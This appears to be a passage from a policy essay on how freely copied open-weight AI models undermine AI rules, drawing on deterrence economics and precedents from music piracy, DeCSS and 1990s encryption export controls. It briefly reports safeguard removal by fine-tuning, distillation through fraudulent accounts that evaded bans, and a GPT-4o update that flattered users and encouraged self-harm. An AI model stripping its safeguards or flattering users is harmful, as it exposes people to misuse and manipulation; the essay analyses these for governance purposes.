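# What happens to AI rules when banned capabilities can be freely copied

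## What free copying does to a rule, and which AI rules are exposed

Governments and the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) restrict what the most capable AI models will do and who may use them. Most of these restrictions rest on the assumption that a few identifiable companies control any dangerous ability, and that officials can contact, inspect or fine those companies. This assumption holds when a developer runs its model as a service, but fails when people can download the model.

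OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has released both models that run on its own servers and models that anyone can download. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, which ran on its servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version for everybody. In August it published gpt-oss-120b as a downloadable file. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) draws this contrast and reports more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. If testers had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected file and asked people to switch, but it could not have forced them to switch or changed or deleted the copies they already had.

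### Weights, and how they get out

In August, OpenAI published the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Producing the weights of a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. A closed model is available only through its developer's own service, where the developer can monitor access or withdraw it. People often call open-weight models "open source", but this usually overstates how open they are. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training data and code, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts. That hardly matters for control, since the weights alone are enough to run a model and to change it.

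A capability is freely copyable when anyone can duplicate it at almost no cost and whoever first published it cannot recall it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the controls available to the developer of a closed model, who can monitor use, cap requests, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or discontinue the model. None of these works on a copy that someone has downloaded. The holder can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples, and can remove its refusals and pass the result on without the developer knowing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of model versions whose safeguards have been deliberately removed, including hundreds made from OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

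Hugging Face can still take a file down. Like search engines, app stores and payment firms, it is an intermediary, a company that stands between publisher and user. A chokepoint is a step that many users must pass through and few parties control. The *International AI Safety Report* rates removal by the big hosts as a significant barrier to casual misusers but a weak one to determined people, who can find a copy stored or hosted elsewhere.

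Most copies exist because a developer chose to publish the model's weights, but weights also leak. On 24 February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later, a link to the full model appeared on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Users put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. That June, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained in a letter that the model was now open to anyone "without monitoring or oversight", according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a summary from Hawley's office. Because Meta had given approved applicants the file itself, a leak needed no break-in. The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of a closed model's weights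 being stolen as of December 2025, though it casts doubt on whether AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

An ability can also spread without anyone copying the weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, which passes on some of its abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the laboratories used resellers, one of whom ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. Anthropic competes with these laboratories and campaigns for export controls against them, so its claims call for some care. It is well placed to count the traffic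 on its own service, but the amount of ability transferred is harder to know, and Anthropic gives no measure of it. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so any ability it gains by distillation can end up in a model that others can download.

Together, these routes keep open-weight models close behind the best closed ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) estimates the gap at only several months. A rule that depends on scarcity works from when a capability first appears in closed models until it reaches open-weight ones, and everyone else has that long to prepare.

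### Four kinds of rule

How much free copying weakens an AI rule depends on what the rule governs. A rule may restrict who can train or release a model, who can have access to one, or what users do with one, or it may punish the harm that results. Each rule is part of a regime, which also includes the bodies, penalties and habits that enforce it.

Rules on training and release apply to a developer before any copy exists. One example is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with its AI Act. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the code as advising makers of both open and closed models to adopt safety measures before release, a stage it emphasises because developers can see so little afterwards. Copying does not weaken such a rule, because companies that train large models are easy to find and have a lot to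 lose. Some of the required safeguards can also remain in the copies. The *International AI Safety Report* describes research in which removing harmful material from the training data resisted later tampering ten times better than safeguards that developers added after training, possibly at some cost to useful abilities. (Casper and colleagues caution that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard.) Release rules are weaker across borders. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra testing, but within weeks of its release DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A release rule in one country therefore encourages displacement, in which a banned activity moves to a place, supplier or product that the rule does not reach.

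Free copying weakens access rules most. Meta limited a model to approved researchers, but the limit held for only a week, and no takedown request could restore it. By contrast, Anthropic switched off two closed models for every customer in June 2026 in response to a US order about foreign users, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). No company could have obeyed such an order about a model already on thousands of private disks. Publishing a model can also take it outside export controls, which generally exempt software and information "in the public domain", as Kolja Brockmann explains in a paper for SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Even where the controls apply, officials have trouble detecting data transfers between computers.

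Rules on use still apply once a model can be freely copied, but the developer can no longer see whether users follow them. A developer that keeps its model closed can check who its customers are, monitor what they ask for and close the accounts of those who break its terms. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, cites the alleged use of Meta's Llama models for Chinese military purposes, which their licence forbids, to show how little a licence can enforce. A hospital or a bank probably still follows such a ban because it has lawyers and a reputation to protect, but the ban does very little to stop a user whom nobody can identify.

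Rules against harm are the least exposed. Someone who uses a model to write fraudulent emails commits fraud whether the model is open or closed, and the crime still leaves a victim, a bank transfer and a police file. Copying makes the investigation harder, because a closed developer holds records and nobody keeps them for a model on a private machine. Anthropic, for example, keeps customer data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days to detect and study attempts to get round the safeguards. Rules against harm also take effect after the damage, which is acceptable for fraud but much less so for a man-made epidemic.

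### What happens to the chance of being caught

The economics of law enforcement gives a way to put this more exactly. Its modern form comes from Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker treats an offender as someone who weighs costs and benefits like anyone else. Let B be the benefit of breaking a rule, p the chance of being caught and punished, and F the penalty. A rational person who does not mind risk breaks the rule when

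B > p × F.

To deter that person, the penalty must be at least B divided by p.

Free copying lowers p in several ways. A person who runs a downloaded model needs no account and leaves no log with the developer. The file is available from many places, and closing one reveals neither the others nor who used them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes what developers can still try. They can plant fingerprints that trace a modified model to its source, or watermarks in what it generates, though both are harder to sustain when the holder can alter the weights. They can also inspect modified versions that people host in public, and treat abuse of their own closed services as a hint of what happens elsewhere. This monitoring tells them something about the kinds of misuse but rarely identifies who is responsible.

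The number of violators matters as much as secrecy. Becker defines p as the share of offences that end in conviction, and the cost of enforcement in his basic model depends on how many convictions the state obtains. If the number of convictions stays fixed, each new violator lowers the odds of conviction for all the others. Suppose an agency can manage 100 convictions a year and breaking the rule is worth $500 to each violator. With 200 violators, p is one half, and a penalty above $1,000 deters them. With 200,000 violators, the same 100 convictions give a p of 0.0005, and the penalty has to exceed $1 million. To restore the old odds, the agency would need 100,000 convictions a year. Copying may also raise B, because a free download saves the violator the money and trouble of getting the capability some other way.

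*The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) shows that if people are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is the largest possible fine combined with a low chance of detection, because fines cost the state little and inspectors cost a lot. But a fine cannot exceed what the violator owns, and few people who download files at home own $1 million. Past that limit, the state can add only prison or similar punishments, which it must pay for. Polinsky and Shavell also note that heavy penalties can lower the chance of punishment by making juries reluctant to convict and leading offenders to try harder to hide. Someone with a downloaded model can hide easily by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

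Evidence on punishment supports the same conclusion. In *Deterrence*, Nagin reviews five studies of imprisonment that he finds convincing. In Richmond, Virginia, federal prosecutors took over gun cases against people with felony records and threatened much longer sentences, with no apparent deterrent effect. Young people in Florida did not offend measurably less on turning 18, when adult penalties begin. Under California's "three strikes" law, arrests were about 20 per cent lower among people one conviction away from a sentence of 25 years or more, though the prison costs probably far outweighed the benefit of the crimes avoided. Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment, and that lengthening an already long sentence achieves little or nothing. These studies cover street crime, so using them to estimate a number for AI would be a stretch.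 Penalties can still work. In one trial, the imminent threat of a short spell in jail was a powerful incentive for people to pay overdue court fines. That threat worked because it was near certain, and free copying removes that certainty.

Some violators remain easy to catch. A company that sells a product built on a forbidden model has an address, customers and a bank account, so both p and the collectable F stay high. Leakage, the share of the banned activity that continues despite the rule, will therefore tend to come from individuals and small groups working in private, and a ban can fail against them while still working against firms.

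The calculation also leaves out people who obey for reasons other than fear. Some obey because they believe the authority is entitled to be obeyed, and a regime with plenty of this legitimacy can manage with a low p. But an agency that can reach only one violator in two thousand has to enforce the rule selectively, and the violators it picks may well ask why it chose them over others who did the same thing.

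### Four older bans

Other legal regimes have already dealt with easy copying. Under copyright law, millions of people copied music and film at home, but almost none did so on a scale worth prosecuting. In the 1990s, the US government tried to stop the export of strong encryption, software that scrambles messages so that outsiders cannot read them. That rule restricted who could have a piece of software, so it is the closest precedent for today's AI access rules. Files for 3D-printed guns require a printer and materials to be useful, much as AI model weights require computing power, so they test whether a regime can stop controlling the file and still control the physical step.

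Drugs do not fit the pattern because they cannot be copied, and someone has to make and ship every dose. But when the police arrest a supplier, another quickly takes over the customers. For the regime, the result is much like deleting a file that then turns up on another host. Resellers likewise opened a new account for each one that Anthropic banned. Drug prohibition also shows what happens when a state answers a low p by raising F year after year.

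In all four cases the banned thing spread anyway, so they can show how a regime weakens and which fallback strategy it adopts once it can no longer prevent access. They can't show how often bans fail, because a fair sample would have to include weapons-grade uranium, which is very hard to make and can't be downloaded.

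## Music and film piracy, from Napster to streaming

Copyright gives the owner of a song or film the exclusive right to copy it. For most of the twentieth century, owners could enforce that right by watching a few businesses, because making illegal copies in quantity took a pressing plant or a roomful of video recorders. That ended in 1999 with two programs: Napster, which let people copy music from one another's computers, and DeCSS, which removed the encryption from DVDs. Record companies and film studios spent the next quarter of a century suing the software companies, then the people who used the software, and eventually the internet providers that connected them.

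### Napster, Grokster and their successors

Napster's users kept music files on their own computers, and its servers stored only a searchable list of who had which song. When a user picked a song, their computer downloaded it directly from another user's, an arrangement called peer-to-peer file sharing. The record companies sued in December 1999, and in *A&M Records v. Napster* (2001) a federal appeals court held the company responsible for its users' copying. The list was central to the ruling because Napster could use it to find and block songs that people were sharing illegally, and the court required it to do so. Users evaded Napster's filter by misspelling titles. Napster could not convince the trial judge that the filter would catch everything, and it shut the service down in July 2001.

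The companies that came next avoided keeping such a list. Grokster and Morpheus distributed software that let users search one another's computers, so neither company could see or stop what people copied. They won in the two lower courts for that reason. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Supreme Court ruled against them on a different ground. They had courted former Napster users and promoted their software for illegal copying, and the court held that a company that promotes its product this way is liable for the copying that follows. Grokster closed within months.

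The record companies won most of these suits, but the copying grew anyway. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2008), a digital-rights group that fought the record companies in court, users moved from Napster to Aimster and AudioGalaxy, then to LimeWire, Morpheus and Kazaa, and some later moved to eDonkey and BitTorrent. When Kazaa and iMesh agreed to filter their networks, users left for programs without filters. A college student had written Napster in a few months, and one unemployed programmer did most of the work on BitTorrent, so a new service almost certainly cost less than the lawsuit that closed the old one. By 2008 much of the traffic ran on open protocols that no company owned. EFF is not a neutral source, but its usage figures come from BigChampagne, a monitoring firm whose data the major labels also used. BigChampagne counted an average of 8.9 million people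 on the networks at any moment in June 2005 and about 10 million in May 2006.

### DeCSS

The film studios' problem was closer to the problem of controlling AI weights, because they wanted to suppress a file. They had encrypted DVDs so that only licensed players could read them. In October 1999 Jon Lech Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, posted DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned the distribution of such tools, and the studios sued Eric Corley, publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, who had posted the program on the magazine's website.

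Judge Lewis Kaplan ruled for the studios in August 2000. He compared ordinary piracy to an epidemic with a single source, which ends when someone shuts the source off, and DeCSS to a disease that passes from person to person, where finding the first carrier does not stop the spread. Kaplan accepted that the program was already all over the internet, but he still barred Corley from posting or linking to it. He reasoned that refusing the order would create the wrong incentives by excusing one violator because others were doing the same. An appeals court upheld the order in 2001.

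The program remained easy to find. Opponents of the ruling copied it to hundreds of websites, printed the code on T-shirts and rewrote it as a poem. Norwegian courts acquitted Johansen in 2003. The ban still worked against businesses. In 2004 the studios won a case against 321 Studios, which sold DVD-copying software in ordinary shops, and the company closed that year. Anyone willing to search could still download a free program that did the same job.

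### The suits against individuals

In 2003 the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the US record companies, began suing people who shared music online. Its investigators used the same file-sharing programs to find users offering songs. They could see only a user's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and needed the internet provider to match it to a name. At first the RIAA subpoenaed providers for names without filing lawsuits, sending more than 1,500 such subpoenas in August and September 2003. Verizon, one of the providers, resisted, and in December an appeals court ended the practice. The RIAA then sued thousands of unnamed defendants and asked judges to make the providers identify them.

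Some early targets embarrassed the industry. EFF describes a 12-year-old girl in public housing who had to pay $2,000 and apologise publicly, and a grandmother whose Macintosh could not run the program she had supposedly used. The RIAA offered an amnesty to people who came forward, deleted their downloads and promised to stop, and 1,108 signed. Most defendants settled for between $3,000 and $11,000, since even a good defence usually cost more than that in lawyers' fees. The RIAA abandoned the campaign in December 2008. By then it had opened proceedings against about 35,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in ABA Journal's *RIAA to Stop Suing Over Music Downloads*.

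These numbers are enough to work out what an American file sharer could expect to pay, which is p × F in Becker's model. EFF cites two estimates of how many people were breaking the rule. The Pew Internet Project put the number of Americans using file-sharing software in early 2004 at more than 20 million, and the research firm NPD counted 15 million households that downloaded from the networks in 2006. With Pew's figure,

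p = 35,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.00175,

or one chance in 571 over the whole campaign, which lasted about five and a quarter years. Multiplying by the typical settlements gives the expected penalty.

| Number of file sharers | Chance of a suit, 2003–08 | Expected penalty, 2003–08 | Expected penalty per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million people (Pew) | 1 in 571 | $5.25 to $19.25 | $1.00 to $3.67 |
| 15 million households (NPD) | 1 in 429 | $7.00 to $25.67 | $1.33 to $4.89 |

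The threat therefore carried an expected cost of $1 to $5 a year, when Apple's iTunes store charged 99 cents a song. Anyone who downloaded more than about five songs a year that they would otherwise have bought could expect to save money.

One family that the RIAA sued had been spending about $30 a month on CDs. A household that replaced purchases of that size with downloads would have saved $360 a year. Since its chance of being sued was about 1 in 3,000 each year, the penalty would have had to be roughly $1.08 million to deter it. In the first of these cases to reach a jury, the jurors ordered Jammie Thomas to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, though the judge later threw out the verdict. Even if every defendant had faced that bill, the expected cost would have been only $74 a year.

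This crude calculation overstates the threat in some ways and understates it in others. More than 20 million people probably used the networks at some point in the five years, which lowers p. The investigators pursued only people who offered files to others, so users who switched sharing off ran almost no risk, and heavy uploaders ran a higher risk than average. People who were sued also lost sleep and time and paid legal fees on top of the settlement, and people may overrate a small risk that is in the news. But even if all this made the threat feel ten times as large, it would have come to no more than about $50 a year.

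The suits appeared to work for a short time. The share of internet users who told Pew they downloaded music fell from 29 per cent in March 2003 to 14 per cent at the end of that year. But Pew's own researchers admitted that the publicity might have influenced the answers, and NPD found that file sharing rose 14 per cent between September and November. By February 2004 Pew's figure was climbing again, partly because of paid services. Fred von Lohmann, an EFF lawyer, conceded in Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008) that the suits had surely deterred some people, though he suspected that some of them had moved to less public ways of copying. A 2007 NPD survey is consistent with his suspicion. It found that copying CDs among friends accounted for 37 per cent of all music consumption, more than file sharing did, and investigators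 could see almost none of this copying. The campaign also made the industry unpopular, and legal scholars have since run experiments on whether harsh copyright penalties turn people against the law itself.

### France's warning letters

France tried a small penalty that was more likely to reach offenders, which fits Nagin's finding that certainty deters more than severity. A 2009 law created an agency, HADOPI, to write to subscribers whose connections showed signs of illegal sharing. The first offence brought an email, the second brought a registered letter, and after the third the agency could refer the case to a prosecutor. Legislators had wanted the agency to cut offenders off from the internet, but the Constitutional Council ruled that only a judge could do that. In 2013 the government dropped disconnection and kept a fine of up to €1,500. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so offenders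 could be fairly likely to get a warning even though fines remained rare.

The main evidence on the law's effect comes from *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales*, by Danaher, Smith and colleagues. They used iTunes sales data from the four major record companies to compare France with a group of other European countries, and assumed that French sales would have followed the same trend without the law. As the public became aware of HADOPI, French sales rose 22 to 25 per cent above that trend, with larger gains in heavily pirated genres.

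Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report* (2012) attributes the rise instead to the spread of the iPhone in France, because iPhone owners bought more from Apple's store. The genre result counts against this, since new phones should lift sales in every genre, but new iPhone owners may have preferred the heavily pirated genres. The record companies supplied the study's data, and Danaher and colleagues disclose that the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), which represents record companies worldwide, paid Danaher to present the results. The study's more important limitation is probably that it links the rise to awareness of the law rather than to punishment, and that awareness can fade once people notice how rarely anyone is fined.

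### Closing and blocking pirate sites

Governments and courts also acted against the sites that supplied the copies. In January 2012 the US government shut down Megaupload, a popular site for storing and sharing films. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) compared changes in legal sales across countries, because if the closure pushed people towards paying, sales should have risen most where Megaupload had been most popular. They estimate that the closure raised three major studios' revenue from digital sales and rentals by 6.5 to 8.5 per cent.

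Claussen and colleagues, in *Piracy and Box Office Movie Revenues*, studied cinema takings instead. Their data covered 1,344 films in 49 countries over five years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Research: Megaupload Shutdown Impacted Box Office Sales*. Takings fell after Megaupload closed, though in some versions of the analysis the fall was too small to distinguish from chance. Takings rose for blockbusters, which were shown on more than 500 screens. The two results can both be right, since a person who can no longer download a film may rent it online without going to the cinema more often. Small films may also have lost free publicity from people who watched a pirated copy and told their friends.

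British courts ordered internet providers to block pirate sites. The blocks included The Pirate Bay, the dominant site, in 2012, a round of 19 sites in 2013 and another of 53 in 2014. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, measured what people did after each round. Blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal sites. Its users went to other pirate sites, or to services that get round the block by disguising a user's location. After the 2014 round, people who had used the blocked sites pirated less and used legal subscription sites 7 to 12 per cent more.

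Danaher, Hersh and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of searching. Users who lose one site already know another, but when dozens disappear at once, they have to find and learn new ones, and some decide that a subscription is easier. In Becker's terms, the blocks did not change p or F, since nobody caught or fined the viewers. They lowered B, the benefit of breaking the rule, by making piracy less convenient. Several dozen countries now block pirate sites, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, but nobody had yet tested whether the gain for legal services lasts.

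### Cox v. Sony

In the United States, where site blocking has not taken hold, the record companies tried to make internet providers police their own customers. They sent Cox Communications, a provider with millions of subscribers, 163,148 notices of infringement, and Cox cut off 32 subscribers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. Sony and other companies sued Cox. In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion for the infringement of more than 10,000 works, or almost $100,000 a work, as Stohr reports in *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*. An appeals court threw out the award but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement.

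On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that finding. Under Justice Clarence Thomas's opinion, as Mann describes it in *Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement. The copyright owner can show this by proving either that the provider actively encouraged infringement or that it tailored the service to it, as Grokster did. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but would have left room for liability where a provider takes active steps to help infringers.

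The ruling leaves the US record companies with much less leverage over general-purpose intermediaries and weakens their $2.6 billion suit against Verizon. Courts can still close a service built for piracy, but a company in Cox's position now has little legal reason to disconnect anyone. Mann expects lawyers to cite the ruling in disputes over AI systems that cause harm their makers never intended.

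### Why the music industry recovered

Global revenue from recorded music fell from $27 billion in 2000 to $15 billion in 2010, according to slides by Danaher, Smith and colleagues, who note that estimates of file sharing's share of the fall range from a fifth to all of it. Revenue was $14 billion in 2014 and $29.6 billion in 2024, according to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*, and $31.7 billion in 2025, according to IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). These figures are not adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices have nearly doubled since 2000, so the 2025 total buys roughly what $17 billion bought then. After inflation, revenue has recovered from its low point but is still well below its level before Napster.

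Possible explanations for the recovery are that legal services became better than piracy and that enforcement against sites and providers made piracy a worse option.

Enforcement does not fit the timing of the recovery in music revenue well. The record companies beat Napster in 2001 and Grokster in 2005 and had sued 35,000 people by 2008, but revenue fell throughout. The closure of Megaupload and the British blocks came shortly before the upturn, so they may have helped. The same is true of legal supply, because Apple had been selling songs since 2003, and in 2008, by IFPI's estimate, people still made 20 unauthorised downloads for every one they paid for. The most likely reason for the recovery is a change in pricing. When songs sold for 99 cents each, piracy saved money on every song. A subscription to a streaming service such as Spotify has a fixed price, so each extra song costs nothing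 more, and it is easier to find than a pirated copy. Paid subscriptions brought in 52.4 per cent of revenue in 2025, or about $16.6 billion, which is nearly as much as the entire increase since 2014.

*Streaming Reaches Flood Stage* (Aguiar and Waldfogel, 2015) found that Spotify took users from both piracy and paid downloads. Every 137 streams displaced the sale of one track, so the industry lost $0.82 from the sale and gained about $0.96 from the streams, at $0.007 each, which the paper treats as roughly even. (Waldfogel had been a consultant to Pandora, another streaming company.) Streaming therefore reduced piracy in its early years without raising the industry's revenue much. Revenue grew later, as the number of paying subscribers rose to 837 million.

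The labels could respond to piracy by selling licensed access because they had always wanted people to hear their music and objected only to not being paid. A government that bans something to stop anyone from having it cannot sell a licensed version instead.

Comparing music with television gives a second test, because the same courts, site blocks and penalties apply to both. A music subscription usually includes almost everything, while television is split between competing services, and some programmes reach some countries late or never. If piracy depended mainly on enforcement, its rates should be similar for the two. Bornas Cayuela, Djail and Wajsman (2024), in *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*, found that the average EU internet user in 2023 visited pirate sources of television 5.1 times a month and pirate sources of music 0.6 times. MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and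 Insights* (2026) gives a similar ratio worldwide, with 83.4 billion visits to pirate television sites in 2025 against 8.4 billion for music. Visit counts are an imperfect comparison, because most pirated music now comes from tools that extract audio from legal streaming sites, one visit to a music site can yield thousands of tracks, and people watch and listen in different ways. But the gap is large, and legal supply explains it better than enforcement does.

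Video piracy rose for a while after 2020, but later figures show it falling again. A report summarised in Wolters Kluwer's *EUIPO publishes report on Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* found that piracy of film, television and music in Europe fell by 20 per cent in 2018, 6 per cent in 2019 and 34 per cent in 2020, to 5.9 visits a month per EU internet user. It then grew until the end of 2021 and levelled off. In 2023 the same three categories accounted for 6.6 visits, most of them for television. Bornas Cayuela (2026), in *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union*, puts piracy of all kinds, including books and software, at 9.2 visits a month in 2024, down from 10.2 the year before. MUSO's worldwide count fell by 14.2 per cent in 2025, with television down 13.8 per cent, film down 30.9 per cent and music down 40.3 per cent. A shortage of new releases after the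 Hollywood strikes of 2023 explains part of the fall in film.

Live sport worries broadcasters most, and MUSO calls it the fastest-growing part of television piracy. Its share of pirate television visits rose from 10.3 to 11.6 per cent, but total pirate television visits shrank, so visits for sport fell slightly, from about 10 billion to 9.7 billion. The real trend could be worse, because MUSO does not count illegal subscription services, which sell hundreds of channels for a small fee through an app or a set-top box. Bornas Cayuela can count visits to the websites where people sign up for these services, but has no data on how much subscribers watch.

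## US export controls on encryption in the 1990s

To read an encrypted message, the recipient needs a secret number called a key. During the Cold War, governments were almost the only users of encryption, and the United States treated encryption equipment as war material. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and can read more of them when foreigners use weak encryption or none. By the early 1990s, banks, software companies and ordinary computer users also wanted encryption, which was now available as software that anyone could copy.

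### The licence and the 40-bit limit

The State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles, so exporting it required a licence. Violators risked ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, so in practice 40 bits became the limit for software that companies sold worldwide. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. But Denning and Baugh (1999) explain in *Easy Guide to Encryption Export Controls* that the law also counted releasing technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which was a worry for any professor with foreign students.

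A key of n bits is a string of n ones and zeros, so there are 2ⁿ possible keys, and each extra bit doubles the number. An eavesdropper without the key can simply try them all. Suppose a machine tests 90 billion keys a second, about the speed of one that EFF, the digital-rights group, built in 1998. For a 40-bit key, the longest possible search takes

2⁴⁰ / 90 billion = 1.1 trillion / 90 billion ≈ 12 seconds.

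| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9.3 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

On average, a search finds the key after trying half the possible keys. A 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as much work to break as a 40-bit key, which helps against a hobbyist but not against a government. At 128 bits, a machine a billion times faster would still need 120 billion years to try every key.

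Even hobbyists could break 40-bit encryption. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke a message protected by the export version of Netscape's web browser. It took eight days on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Netscape offered Americans a 128-bit version, but they had to prove that they qualified. Many used the 40-bit version instead, so the export controls weakened encryption for Americans too.

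### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. He hurried to finish it because a Senate bill would have urged communications companies to ensure that the government could obtain readable text. A friend posted PGP on American online forums that June, and copies reached other countries within days. Zimmermann's own cipher turned out to be weak. In September 1992 programmers in the Netherlands and New Zealand released a second version with a stronger cipher developed in Switzerland, which had a 128-bit key.

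Customs investigators began questioning Zimmermann in early 1993, and a federal grand jury considered whether the posting had been an illegal export. The government dropped the case in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving a reason. In Becker's terms, the penalty (F) was very large, but the probability of punishment (p) was zero for nearly everyone who had a copy. A Norwegian who downloaded PGP from a server in Finland was not breaking American law. The rule could stop the spread only if it deterred every American who had the file from sending it abroad.

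The controls also exempted books. In 1994 the State Department ruled that anyone could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that prints the source code (the human-readable text) of several ciphers. It then refused to let Phil Karn, an engineer, export a floppy disk containing the same code. Karn sued and lost in district court. PGP's supporters used the exemption. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book in 1995, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. In 1997 they shipped the source code of a later version to Europe as printed books, and volunteers there scanned more than 6,000 pages and rebuilt the program.

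### The Clipper chip

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed an approved form of encryption that the police could decrypt. This was similar to the record companies' licensed alternative, which eventually won customers back.

The Clipper chip encrypted telephone calls using an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, far stronger than the export limit. Each chip also had its own permanent key, and two government agencies each held half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a short block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the permanent key. Police with a warrant could intercept the block, get the two halves from the agencies and listen to the call.

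The receiving chip checked that the block was genuine and refused to work otherwise. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, noticed that the check was only 16 bits long, so one random block in 65,536 would pass it. Blaze calculated that a user could find such a block in about 42 minutes on average and then make encrypted calls that the police could not decrypt.

The flaw was embarrassing, but the lack of buyers probably contributed more to the chip's failure. Nobody had to use the chip, and in a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed it. AT&T put it in a telephone device that hardly anyone outside the government bought. The criminals and foreign governments whose calls the police and the NSA most wanted to hear had the least reason to choose it. The administration gave up on the chip in 1996.

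The Clinton administration still sought access to encryption keys. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department and let companies export products of any key length if the authorities could recover the keys. For two years companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a plan for adding it to later products. Lotus had already made a private deal. From 1996 the export version of its Notes software used 64-bit keys but gave the NSA 24 of the bits, so the agency had to find only the other 40. Swedish officials who used Notes were surprised when Swedish newspapers reported this in 1997.

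In 1998, a subcommittee of business and police representatives advising the Commerce Department found that foreign competitors and governments were telling customers that all American encryption had a back door. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999* (1999) surveyed national policies and found little support for key recovery among other governments.

### The courts disagree about code

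The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish a cipher called Snuffle. In 1995 he sued with EFF's help, arguing that source code is speech and that the First Amendment forbids the government from requiring a licence to speak. A federal judge in California agreed in 1996, and an appeals court panel upheld the decision two to one in May 1999.

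Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. In 1998 a judge there ruled that the First Amendment did not protect source code, because people write it mainly to make a machine do something and only rarely to express an idea. The appeals court for that region reversed the decision in April 2000, ruling that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

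No surviving appeals court ruling struck down the controls, and the Supreme Court never took up the question, although people often credit these cases with ending the controls. The California appeals court withdrew its ruling in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could hear the case, but they never did because the government changed the rules first. The Ohio ruling came three months after that change. It held only that code gets some First Amendment protection, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the new rules gave it enough. The question was still unsettled when publishers of gun files later brought their own First Amendment suits.

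The litigation probably influenced officials, who faced a real chance of losing the whole licensing system at once. Bills on encryption exports also cleared committees in both houses of Congress in 1999 but then stalled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

### Foreign products and a broken standard

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a report by a committee with members from law, intelligence and computer science. The committee thought wide use of encryption was inevitable in the long run and would do more good than harm. It recommended allowing exports of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's own 56-bit cipher, and gradually relaxing the other controls without abolishing them.

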